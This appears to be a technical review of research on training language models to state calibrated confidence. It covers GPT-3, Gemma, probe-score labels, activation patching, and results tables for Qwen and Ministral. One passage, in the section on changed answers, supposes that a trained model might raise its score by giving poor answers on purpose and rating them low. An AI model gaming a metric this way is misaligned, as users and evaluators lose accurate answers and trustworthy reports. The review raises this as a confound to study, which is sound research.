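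Two further tests suggested that this information was present before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues first used a version of GPT-3 trained to compare meanings to turn each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A linear probe on the embeddings predicted correctness with a Brier score of 0.140 on Multiply-divide, close to the fine-tuned model's score, but did worse on Multi-answer, with a score of 0.312. They then left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put labelled examples in the prompt. With 50 examples, its confidence was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's. Fifty examples cover few of the tasks and difficulty levels, so GPT-3 probably didn't learn new features from them that would work on different tasks.

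Lin and colleagues tentatively conclude that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had. Their tests support the idea that GPT-3 drew on features it had before the training, but these could be features of the question rather than signs that a particular answer was wrong. A model that recognised the sub-task and recalled its own accuracy on it would fit the labels perfectly. Later experiments tested accuracy-trained models on unfamiliar questions, where it is easier to tell what their confidence tracks.

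### Ten attempts at each question

Scoring several answers to each question gives every question its own label. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google.

Useful stated confidence is hard to get from small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers. The study also graded each model's ratings as Valid, Indeterminate or Invalid, using a screen adapted from checks on psychological questionnaires. All seven models were graded Invalid, which happens if, for example, more than 95% of a model's ratings fall on the same side of 50%.

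Gemma 3 4B was no better. It answered 57.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly but stated at least 95% confidence in 97.7% of its answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer. Linear probes had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837 depending on the layer and token, and the highest came from a middle layer at the end of the answer.

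Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other TriviaQA questions ten times each and turned the number of correct answers into a confidence label. Zero correct answers became 5%, one became 15%, two became 25%, and so on up to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired the question with the model's most common answer and this label. Cacioli then used LoRA to fine-tune the model to produce both the answer and the confidence, whereas GPT-3 had learned only the confidence.

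The paper calls these labels self-consistency, but they are empirical accuracy, because they count answers that match the key.

### A filter that removed low confidence

Cacioli preregistered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses, settings and decision rules before collecting results. The plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 of the 2,000 questions.

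Gemma had answered 963 of the 2,000 questions correctly all ten times, 729 incorrectly all ten times, and 308 with mixed results. The filter removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, including all 729 questions with a 5% label, and 87% of the remaining questions had a label of 95%. A model can fit such labels fairly well by always giving 95% confidence. After training, Gemma gave at least 95% confidence to 98.4% of its answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the preregistered rules, the verdict was "Stop". GPT-3 had the opposite problem when it was trained on few high labels and then tested on easy questions.

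Cacioli then put the 893 questions back and trained again with the same settings. This run was exploratory because Cacioli designed it after seeing the planned run fail and tested it on the same 1,000 questions.

| Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers given at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Preregistered run, with filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
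| Exploratory run, without filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Control with shuffled labels | 0.501 | not reported | not reported |

The gain is too large to be sampling noise, though the paper's two figures for it don't quite match. The AUROCs differ by 0.220, but comparing the models question by question gives an estimate of 0.168, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.132 to 0.203. It is less certain whether the result holds elsewhere, since it comes from one training run of one model. Cacioli calls for a preregistered replication without the filter.

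The control used the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence labels, so they no longer corresponded to the questions. The model fitted the shuffled labels about as closely as the real ones during training, but on new questions its confidence was no better than chance. The improvement therefore comes from learning which questions go with which labels, not from extra training, practice with the format or seeing a wide range of numbers.

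The model could learn to separate right from wrong answers by recognising hard questions. To test for more than this, Cacioli divided the test questions into easy, medium and hard according to how many of ten attempts the model got right. If training had taught the model to detect its own errors, its confidence should also separate right from wrong answers within a group. AUROC rose by 0.176 on hard questions, but the confidence interval ran from −0.214 to 0.374. It fell by 0.233 on medium questions, and on easy ones confidence was too uniform to analyse. Few questions produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, so these figures are weak evidence either way, but they give no sign that the model learned to do more than recognise difficulty.

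### Two confidence levels

The unfiltered model almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Of the 1,000 test answers, it gave 95% to 498, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% to 494, of which 22.3% were right.

These figures explain the AUROC. About 384 of the 494 right answers had high confidence, or 77.7%, compared with about 114 of the 498 wrong ones, or 22.9%. When confidence takes only two values, AUROC is

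(1 + 0.777 − 0.229) / 2 = 0.774

The same confidence is badly calibrated. It is 17.9 points too high for answers given 95% confidence and 17.3 points too low for those given 5%. Cacioli reports no ECE, but the published figures imply one of about 0.18. Before training, the ECE must have been at least 0.36, because average confidence was at least 93% and accuracy was 57.2%, so training at least halved it. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would remove nearly all the remaining error without changing AUROC.

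Cacioli attributes the binary output to the labels, 85% of which were 5% or 95%. The model also always produced the most probable token, which may have contributed. If it assigned "95" three times the probability of "5", it would state 95%, although the probability-weighted average of the two is about 73%. Using such averages with GPT-3, Lin and colleagues lowered the calibration error on Multi-answer from 0.164 to 0.146. Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, instead uses probe scores as labels, which aren't restricted to a few values.

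Cacioli also compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with the 0.999 obtained by counting correct answers among ten samples for each test question, and calls the difference a 22.5% loss from compressing ten samples into one reply. But that count requires the answer key for the test questions, so a user couldn't get the same signal by asking ten times. The percentage is also measured from an AUROC of zero, and measured from chance, which is 0.5, the loss is 45%. The best probe is a more useful comparison because it needs no answer key once fitted. Stated confidence closed 78% of the distance to the probe's 0.837, though the probe scored the original model's answers and the trained model's answers had changed.

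### Answers that changed with the confidence

Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points in the unfiltered run. This loss also makes the AUROC harder to interpret. A model can improve its AUROC by getting better at judging its answers, or by giving answers that are easier to judge. For example, on questions it sometimes gets right, it might stop trying, give a poor answer and rate it 5%. Cacioli acknowledges that the study can't separate these explanations.

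Cacioli argues that the control with shuffled labels helps, because the model trained on those labels should show the discrimination too if the loss of accuracy alone produced it. But the paper doesn't give that model's accuracy on TriviaQA, so it isn't clear that its accuracy fell as much.

Training on wrong answers can't be the whole cause of the drop, because accuracy fell by 7.6 points in the filtered run, where every training answer was right. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, measured the effect of wrong answers directly. They trained models to add phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence" to their answers, and varied the number of wrong answers per question in the training data. With three wrong answers instead of none, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 for Instruct-T5, a small model that hadn't seen the tasks before, but its accuracy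 fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. For FLAN-T5, which had already trained on the tasks, AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.883 and accuracy barely changed.

Instruct-T5 reached 0.723 with only right answers in its training set because a right answer could have a low-confidence label. Hager and colleagues based each label on how often the model gave that answer, so right answers that it rarely gave got low labels. GPT-3's correct rounding with its 19% label is a similar case. Gemma's filtered training set lacked low-confidence labels, which can come with right answers as well as wrong ones.

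A cleaner test would keep the answers fixed, as with GPT-3. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and then add a confidence. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes another option. The label is still the share of sampled answers that are correct, but the model is trained only on the confidence tokens. It therefore isn't trained to reproduce wrong answers, although its answers can still change because the same weights produce the answers and the confidence.

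### An unexplained gain on MMLU

Cacioli also tested Gemma on 498 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. None of these questions had been in the training set. The unfiltered model's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, a much smaller gain than on TriviaQA, and its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much about other subjects, especially as it got worse at trivia.

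The two models wrote their answers in different formats, and Cacioli used a separate parser (a program that extracts the chosen option) for each. The original model wrote "Answer: C", and its parser extracted an answer from all 498 replies. The trained model wrote a lower-case letter and the text of the option, and its parser extracted an answer from 470. Accuracy would still be about 73% if the other 28 replies were all wrong, so they can't account for the gain. But Cacioli reports checking only the original model's parser for mistakes. The change of format may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had, which is one of three explanations Cacioli offers.

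The control can't settle whether the correct labels caused the gain, because the model trained on shuffled labels wrote long explanations and the parser could read only 66 of its 498 replies. Its accuracy of 56.1% is based on about 37 right answers, and the readable replies may not be typical. The body of the paper states that the control confirms that the correct labels caused the gain. The safer reading is in the abstract, which says that the low number of readable replies prevents a fully controlled comparison.

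### Balancing the labels

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, address both the shortage of intermediate labels and the risk of learning wrong answers. They sampled 50 answers to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B and gave each answer the label

c = 0.5 q + 0.5 z

Here q is the share of the 50 answers that were right, and z is 1 if this answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets a label of 65% and a wrong one gets 15%. The two labels always differ by 50 points for the same question. GPT-3's labels were the same for right and wrong answers.

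As with Gemma, most labels were extreme, with 61% exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues chose 349 examples for each of 100 label values. They trained the confidence tokens on every example, but trained the reasoning and answer only when the answer was right.

This avoided most of the accuracy loss seen in Gemma. Averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5%, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 and AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799. The model differs from Gemma in size and in its use of written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which change to the method mattered.

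On eight other datasets, mostly factual questions, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Wang and colleagues regard this as a limit of supervised fine-tuning and follow it with reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, the trained model's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its AUROC dropped from 0.758 to 0.641, so a user would have found it harder to tell which answers to trust. On DROP, reading questions that the model answered correctly about 80% of the time, its Brier score rose from 0.182 to 0.333, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every answer.

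## Probe scores as training labels in eight instruction-tuned models

Labels based on empirical accuracy can cluster at 0 and 1, because a small model gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time. A probe can produce any value between 0 and 1 from a single answer. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli used probe scores as confidence labels for eight instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

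Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95–99%. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight models, and Cacioli treats the probe for the eighth, Qwen 72B, as an outlier. Stated confidence can average this high and still be informative, for example if a model says 99% when it is right and 97% when it is wrong. But in Cacioli's study of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, its AUROC was only 0.527 to 0.683, and even that depended on the few answers rated below the maximum. Asking those models for one of ten phrases instead of a number didn't help. The accuracy of five of them fell below 5%, apparently because the rating instructions disrupted their answers.

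### From probe score to label

Cacioli's method fits a linear probe on a model's hidden states and uses the probe's scores for the model's answers as confidence labels. LoRA fine-tuning then trains the model to state those scores. For an answer like York, which a probe scored at 66.5%, the model would learn to say about 66%. Because York is wrong, a label based only on correctness would be 0.

Graded labels also avoid a problem that may have affected Gemma 3 4B. If a model is right on 70% of similar questions and is trained on labels of only 0 and 100, it will write 100 every time when it always writes its most probable number. With probe scores as labels, the values for all these questions are near 70, so the model can learn to write 70.

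Probe scores also make it possible to label any number of ungraded questions, because only fitting the probe requires an answer key. However, the labels reproduce the probe's mistakes, and a model trained on the York example would learn to favour a wrong answer. An overfitted probe would also give scores close to 0 or 1 to the answers used to fit it, making the labels little different from right-or-wrong labels. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each answer with a probe fitted on other answers.

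After training, the model can run without the probe. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps the probe and uses its output to adjust the model's attention heads.

Cacioli's choice of weights to train reflects the idea that the model has information about correctness that doesn't reach its output. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the layer passes on. An output projection then writes the result into the hidden state, and a small network called an MLP processes the state at each token separately. After the last layer, the language model head turns the final state into token probabilities.

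Cacioli trained the key and output projections and the three projections in each MLP, but left the queries, values and language model head unchanged. Any change in stated confidence must therefore come from changes in the hidden states that reach the head. Training could move existing information around, but the MLPs could also learn to compute something new, such as a better estimate of how obscure a question is.

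### Results by model size

Cacioli reports that training recovered 91–115% of the probes' discrimination in the stated confidence of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage curriculum (two rounds of training in a set order) closed 66% of the gap. The 66% figure is for the logit readout, a score computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible confidence tokens, and not for the number the model writes.

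| Test after training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 6 seeds | 0.836 ± 0.011 |
| Qwen 7B, 6 seeds | 0.801 ± 0.022 |
| Mistral 7B, 6 seeds | 0.771 ± 0.017 |
| 70B model, logit readout | 0.797 |
| GSM8K, logit readout, 10 seeds | 0.862 ± 0.013 |
| NQ, out-of-domain | 0.757 |
| PopQA, out-of-domain | 0.834 |

The paper's abstract doesn't say whether the rows without a named signal refer to written numbers or the readout. Repeating the training with new seeds, which set random choices such as the order of the examples, changed the results little. This makes them much more reliable than the single successful run with Gemma 3 4B. The results differ more between model families than between seeds.

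It is tempting to conclude from the fall from 91–115% to 66% that the method works less well in large models, but the two percentages may measure different things. One way to calculate recovery is to divide the AUROC of stated confidence by that of the probe. Cacioli used a ratio of this kind in the Gemma experiment. The other way is to take the share of the distance between the starting AUROC and the probe's that training has closed:

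ratio = AUROC_trained / AUROC_probe

share of gap = (AUROC_trained − AUROC_start) / (AUROC_probe − AUROC_start)

The ratio gives much higher figures than the share of the gap between chance and the probe. With a probe at 0.80, a ratio of 91% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.728, which is only 76% of the way from chance to the probe. If the 70B model's probe was between 0.76 and 0.88, the readout's 0.797 would be at least 91% of it by the ratio, and the large model would have done about as well as the weakest of the smaller ones. If the figures for the smaller models are also shares of the gap, the fall at 70B is real.

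If the 70B model reached an AUROC of 0.797 by closing 66% of the gap to a probe at 0.88 or below, it must have started at about 0.64 or higher, so training added at most about 0.16.

Training also helped on NQ, the search-engine questions, and PopQA, which asks about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure, although the model hadn't trained on either set. The AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834 are higher than those in the saturation study, but that study used other questions and mostly smaller models. Wang and colleagues' accuracy-based labels lowered average AUROC outside mathematics, but their model had trained on mathematics, whereas NQ and PopQA contain short factual questions like those in TriviaQA. A model could also do well on PopQA by stating lower confidence about obscure names, without detecting errors in its answers.

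Cacioli also tried using confidence to decide when a model should look something up, and reports a 2.17-fold difference in accuracy, presumably between answers above and below the confidence threshold. Such a ratio depends on the threshold and on how hard the questions are. Gemma's answers at 95% confidence were right about 3.5 times as often as those at 5%, although both confidence levels were badly calibrated. The ratio also doesn't measure how many answers the retrieved documents corrected, which matters more when deciding whether to build such a system.

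### Recovery above 100%

A recovery of 115% means that the trained model's confidence ranked answers better than one particular probe did, which could happen in several ways. It can't mean that the model expressed more information than it had.

The probe may have missed information because it usually reads one layer at one token, so its AUROC is only a lower limit on what the hidden states reveal. When the model states its confidence, it can draw on many tokens and combine their information nonlinearly. This could explain why the readout beat the probe on GSM8K, where evidence of an arithmetic mistake may be spread over several steps. The choice of probe matters even for trivia. In the Gemma experiment, Cacioli's main probe read the last layer and had an AUROC of 0.805, while a probe on a middle layer reached 0.837. If stated confidence also had an AUROC of 0.837, its ratio to the probe's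 AUROC would be 104% with the main probe and 100% with the middle-layer probe.

Training can also remove some of the probe's errors. If the probe overrates some answers and underrates similar ones because of chance patterns in the data used to fit it, a model trained on many such labels may learn the average. It would then rank new answers better than the probe does.

As with Gemma, the answers may have become easier to judge, which would be a less welcome explanation. Cacioli reports that 17% of answers changed. If so, a probe fitted on the original model's answers would be the wrong comparison. Fitting a new probe on the trained model's hidden states and answers could test this explanation, as could having the trained model rate the original answers.

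Chance could explain why a trained model scored above its probe if the excess is small, which depends on how Cacioli calculated recovery. If recovery is the model's AUROC divided by the probe's, and the probe's is 0.76, then 115% means that the model reached 0.874. That excess of 0.114 is about five times the largest variation between seeds in the table. If recovery is instead the share of the gap closed between a starting AUROC of 0.55 and the probe's, 115% means that the model reached about 0.79, an excess of 0.03.

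Even a recovery of exactly 100% wouldn't show that the model reports what the probe detects. Suppose a probe gives high scores to four of five right answers and one of five wrong ones. Stated confidence could be high for a different set of four right answers and a different wrong one. Both would have an AUROC of 0.8 but differ on four of the ten answers. Testing whether stated confidence follows the probe would require comparing the two scores answer by answer.

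### The written number and the logit readout

A model usually writes only its most probable confidence token, and the reader never sees the probabilities of the others. Cacioli's logit readout uses the whole softmax distribution over the confidence tokens as a continuous score. One simple way to get such a score is the probability-weighted average that Lin and colleagues used with GPT-3:

readout = Σ c · P(c)

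For example, a model might write "90" after two answers. For the first, it might give 90 a probability of 0.95 and 50 a probability of 0.05, so the average is 88. For the second, the probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.45, so the average is 72. The readout ranks the first answer higher, but a user sees 90 both times. At the extreme, a model could write the same number after every answer, so that its written numbers had an AUROC of 0.5, while its readout ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

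The readout can be useful without any calibration training. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a similar score, which averages over the possible tens digits and the possible units digits. To reach 98% accuracy on the answers it kept, a system had to reject 39.7% of examples using the written numbers, but only 28.1% using the averaged score. The written numbers clustered on a few values, so a small change in the threshold rejected a large group of answers. A fair test of Cacioli's training therefore compares the readout before and after training, because a gain over the original written numbers would come partly from reading the probabilities.

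Cacioli concludes that the readout "universally rescues" cases in which the written confidence fails. The readout is practical for a developer with access to token probabilities, because it needs only one answer and no separate probe. But it doesn't improve the written confidence that a reader sees, so the success reported at 70B doesn't show that the model's written confidence now matches its internal signal. The developer could display the readout next to each answer, but could do the same with a probe score.

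The shortfall at 70B probably isn't due to a lack of internal information. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions in that model's hidden states associated with uncertainty about its answers. Cacioli also notes that the readout was the first confidence signal at 70B to be Valid under the screen that all seven smaller models had failed, but that screen is easy to pass. It counts confidence of at least 50% as high and mainly flags signals that are nearly constant or point the wrong way. A model that gets half its answers right could pass while giving high confidence to 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, although the split between high and low confidence would have an AUROC of only 0.525. The readout's AUROC of 0.797 is much better evidence of its usefulness than passing the screen.

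Cacioli also reports an ECE of 0.042, but only after Platt scaling, which passes a score s through a sigmoid with two fitted constants:

p = σ(a·s + b)

Fitting the rescaling parameters a and b requires graded answers and produces a corrected score that the model itself never writes. Rescaling can give even uninformative confidence a low ECE, so the ECE after rescaling is weak evidence that the training worked. Judging the calibration of a trained model's own reports requires the ECE of the numbers it writes, before any correction.

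### Swapping hidden states between models

Cacioli interprets the original models' poor confidence as a routing failure, in which a model has information about whether its answer is right, but little of it reaches the position where the model produces its confidence. In this interpretation, training lets more of that information reach the position. Cacioli tested this with activation patching, which involves copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes.

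Here the two runs come from the model before and after training. In the forward direction, the trained model's state at the confidence position replaces the original model's state there. If the original model then gives confidence like the trained model's, the trained state contains what the original state lacked. In the reverse direction, the original state replaces the trained one, and the trained model should lose its improvement. Cacioli reports effects of 91% forward and 89% in reverse. Patching a position in the middle of the question gave results at chance.

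The forward result shows that the original model can produce informative confidence when given a suitable state at that position, with no retraining after the patched layer. The reverse result shows that the trained model depends on that state and cannot compensate for its loss. Together, they place the effect of training at or before the confidence position, as a routing failure would require. This also fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 27B stores something like confidence just after its answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

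But some of the patching results would occur under almost any account. Both models have the same language model head, which reads only the final hidden state, so replacing that state in the last layer must reproduce the other model's next token exactly, whatever training changed. The effect of patching grew almost steadily with depth, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between layer and effect. Cacioli counts this as support, but later states are closer to the finished output, so the effect should grow with depth even if training taught the model to compute an entirely new signal. The most informative layers are the early and middle ones, where the output number isn't yet fixed.

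The control position is also an easy one, because a state in the middle of a question can't contain information about an answer that comes later. The control shows that patching doesn't work at every position. A harder control would use a position after the answer but before the confidence, such as the line break that Kumaran and colleagues studied.

Cacioli calls the effect selective because 83% of answers were unchanged. If the model writes its answer before its confidence, patching the confidence position can't change the answer, so this figure presumably compares answers before and after training. It suggests that training left most answers unchanged, but it doesn't show that training affected only confidence.

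Other studies suggest that training makes use of an existing signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined hidden states at the confidence token before and after calibration training. After training, the states lay along a smoother line from low to high confidence, and most of the model's errors came with low confidence. The paper locates the change in a late step that turns an existing signal into words. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that, even before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence matched its uncertainty between answer options better than chance, and that LoRA fine-tuning improved the match. However, this match does not measure whether confidence tracks correctness, because the model's uncertainty can be low when its answer is wrong.

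Cacioli acknowledges that the patching doesn't trace the effect to particular components of the model, such as attention heads or MLPs. It therefore can't show whether the trained model reads the same information as the probe. One could test this by giving the trained model the original model's hidden states for the question and answer, while letting it process the confidence request itself. If its confidence remained informative, training must have improved how the model reads information already present in those states. If not, training probably changed how the model evaluates its answer.

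The original models' overconfidence may have another explanation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies circuits, or groups of connected components, that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. The signal of a likely error might therefore reach the confidence position but be outweighed by a stronger push towards a high number. Training could fix this by weakening that push, without creating a new path for the signal. Cacioli's patching results fit either explanation, because replacing the whole hidden state at the confidence position would change both the signal and the push.

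## Probe scores as training labels in reasoning models

Cacioli tested accuracy labels and probe labels on different models, so the results don't show which kind works better. *Calibration, Not Answer Selection* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a revised and retitled version of the paper with the York example, compares training on accuracy labels, probe labels and answer consistency, using the same models, questions and training settings. The models are two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Nearly a quarter of Qwen's replies mention a confidence number in the written reasoning, so training has to change the reasoning as well as the final number.

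### From 300,000 traces to 10,000 examples

The method, probe-guided self-distillation, trains a model on its own replies after changing the confidence in them. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 replies, or traces, to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions. A linear probe at the last token before the answer then gave each trace a probability p of being right. The trace's new confidence is this probability as a whole number from 1 to 100:

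s = min(100, max(1, round(100p)))

In the York trace, the model put its confidence at around 85% in its reasoning and wrote "York, 85" on the last line. A program changed both numbers to 66 to match the probe's estimate and left the wrong answer and the rest of the reasoning unchanged. The program only replaces numbers next to words such as "confident" or "sure", so it doesn't change dates and statistics.

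A new number can clash with the words around it, for example when an answer described as definitely true gets a confidence of 35. For each question, the researchers therefore checked the traces one by one, starting with the trace whose probe score was closest to the question's average. They rejected traces with several or conflicting confidence numbers. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B-it, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning, wording and new number fitted together, and the researchers added the first trace rated 5 to the training set. The judge had no answer key, so this step added no information about correctness.

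The filter could still skew the labels, as the filter in Cacioli's Gemma experiment did. Ministral's uncertain traces tend to be long and contain conflicting numbers, and only about 19% of those with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter. When Xi and colleagues cut the set to 10,000 traces, they corrected for this by matching its share of right answers to the share in the full pool. This lowered Ministral's average ECE across the four test sets to 0.105, from 0.123 with random selection, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

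They then trained all the weights of the base checkpoint, which is the model before any training to follow instructions or to reason. They weighted Qwen's confidence tokens three times as heavily as the other tokens, because a few digits would otherwise have little influence next to a long piece of reasoning. They chose supervised fine-tuning after lightly tuned reinforcement learning had left Qwen's average stated confidence above 90%. Wang and colleagues attribute this difficulty to models rarely producing low numbers that training could reward.

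For comparison, Xi and colleagues made training sets labelled with empirical accuracy and with answer consistency, neither of which requires the model's hidden states. Another variant labels each trace with the average probe score of all 20 traces for its question. The label for a trace that answered York would then also depend on the probe's scores for the other 19, including any that answered Glasgow.

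### Results for each kind of label

The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The out-of-domain figures are averages over NQ-open, EntityQuestions (simple questions about people, places and works) and SimpleQA-Verified (hard factual questions).

| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
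| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained without relabelling | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Accuracy labels | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Consistency labels | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe labels | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Question-level probe labels | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.784 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

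Training on traces with the original confidence numbers changed little, so the improvement comes from the labels. Rescaling worked very well on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. Qwen answers 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so the right correction there is far too small for datasets where it answers 26% correctly.

Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.9% to 74.9%, whereas Gemma 3 4B lost 7.5 points when Cacioli trained it on accuracy labels. Qwen's gain came from starting with the base checkpoint, not from the labels. It reached 74.7% without relabelling, and stayed at 72.9% when Xi and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. The model trained from the base checkpoint mentioned the right answer in its reasoning more often (78.9% of the time, compared with 76.4%), which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

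Xi and colleagues argue in the main text that probe labels work better because they score each trace separately, but their question-level variant suggests otherwise. Without separate scores, out-of-domain ECE fell slightly for Qwen and substantially for Ministral. The trace-level and question-level labels are hard to distinguish in Qwen's training set, where they differ by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.7 in Ministral's, because the filter tends to select traces close to the question's average.

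Ministral's out-of-domain ECE was 0.634 before training, 0.251 with accuracy labels, 0.169 with consistency labels, 0.140 with probe labels and 0.089 with question-level probe labels. AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.734 with accuracy labels and to 0.783 with probe labels. The paper's main results give an ECE of 0.129 for probe labels, but that figure appears to come from an earlier training run. The researchers chose that run's probe partly using validation questions from two of the out-of-domain datasets, so 0.140 is the better measure of out-of-domain calibration. The gap between consistency labels and probe labels was much smaller for Ministral than for Qwen.

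Low ECE on the hardest questions overstates how good the trained model's confidence is. After training with probe labels, Qwen answered only 7.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Its confidence on these questions was much less misleading than the original model's, but its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the score of about 0.070 it would have gotten by stating 7.6% for every answer.

### Distance to the probe

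Training Qwen on probe labels closed 89% of the internal–verbal gap in ECE, or (0.542 − 0.113) / (0.542 − 0.062). This is the same calculation as for AUROC. Question-level probe labels closed 92%, accuracy labels 66% and consistency labels 64%. But rescaling closed 56% without adding any information about which answers are right, so ECE overstates how well the weaker methods work. Measured by AUROC, accuracy labels closed only 40% of the gap and probe labels 85%.

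With question-level labels, Ministral closed 102% of the gap, since its ECE after training was 0.089, lower than the probe's 0.100. As with Cacioli's figures above 100%, this may be because the probe scored the original model's answers, while the trained model rated its own, which were more often right.

Xi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions for which the original Qwen and every trained version gave a usable number at least half the time. The ranking held, so answers without a usable number don't explain it. Averaged over all four datasets, ECE was 0.449 for the original model, 0.191 after training on consistency labels, 0.088 after training on probe labels and 0.049 for the probe itself.

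The choice of probe is a larger source of uncertainty. On TriviaQA validation data, 40 probe configurations for Qwen performed about as well as the one used. The worst out-of-domain ECEs among them were 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. The trained model would have closed the whole gap if it had been compared with a probe near these worst results. The 89% figure is therefore rough, and the reduction from 0.542 to 0.113 is the firmer result.

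### A rival that trains on correctness

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen with ConfTuner, which adjusts only the final confidence number by scoring it against whether the answer was right. In a single run, the model's out-of-domain ECE was 0.124 and its AUROC was 0.815, averaged over the same three datasets. That AUROC is higher than the probe's and than the model's after training on any of the label sets.

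ConfTuner started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, so the fairest comparison is with the version of probe-guided self-distillation that also started there. That version had an ECE of 0.135, an AUROC of 0.774 and a Brier score of 0.154. ConfTuner did better on all three, with a Brier score of 0.136, but somewhat worse on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.048 compared with 0.031. These results support the claim that a probe score is a better label than a question's empirical accuracy, but not the broader claim that training on probe scores is better than training on plain correctness.

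The final number agreed with the reasoning far more often with probe labels than with ConfTuner. When ConfTuner's model mentioned a confidence while reasoning, 28% of its replies ended with a number more than 20 points away from it. In one typical case, the reasoning gave a confidence of about 60%, but the final number was 20%. With probe labels this happened in 0.1% of such replies, because the researchers had also changed the numbers inside the reasoning. ConfTuner's numbers were better ranked, but a user who reads the reasoning would find them hard to interpret.

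### Multiple-choice questions in shuffled order

Xi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on multiple-choice questions from 40 MMLU subjects, where a model can be right by guessing and shuffling the options changes the prompt but not the question. They shuffled the options separately for each of a question's 20 training traces. To keep the probe from scoring answers it had been fitted on, they fitted one probe on each half of the questions and used it to label the other half. They then asked each of 1,502 test questions in four orders, so that the right option appeared once in every position. They also ran an out-of-domain test on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro.

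| Qwen3-14B | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | Spread across orders, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.127 | 0.697 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy labels | 0.109 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.773 | 0.072 |
| Probe labels | 0.023 | 0.854 | 0.058 | 0.843 | 0.036 |
| Question-level probe labels | 0.023 | 0.856 | 0.057 | 0.848 | 0.035 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.030 | 0.857 | 0.089 | 0.828 | 0.051 |

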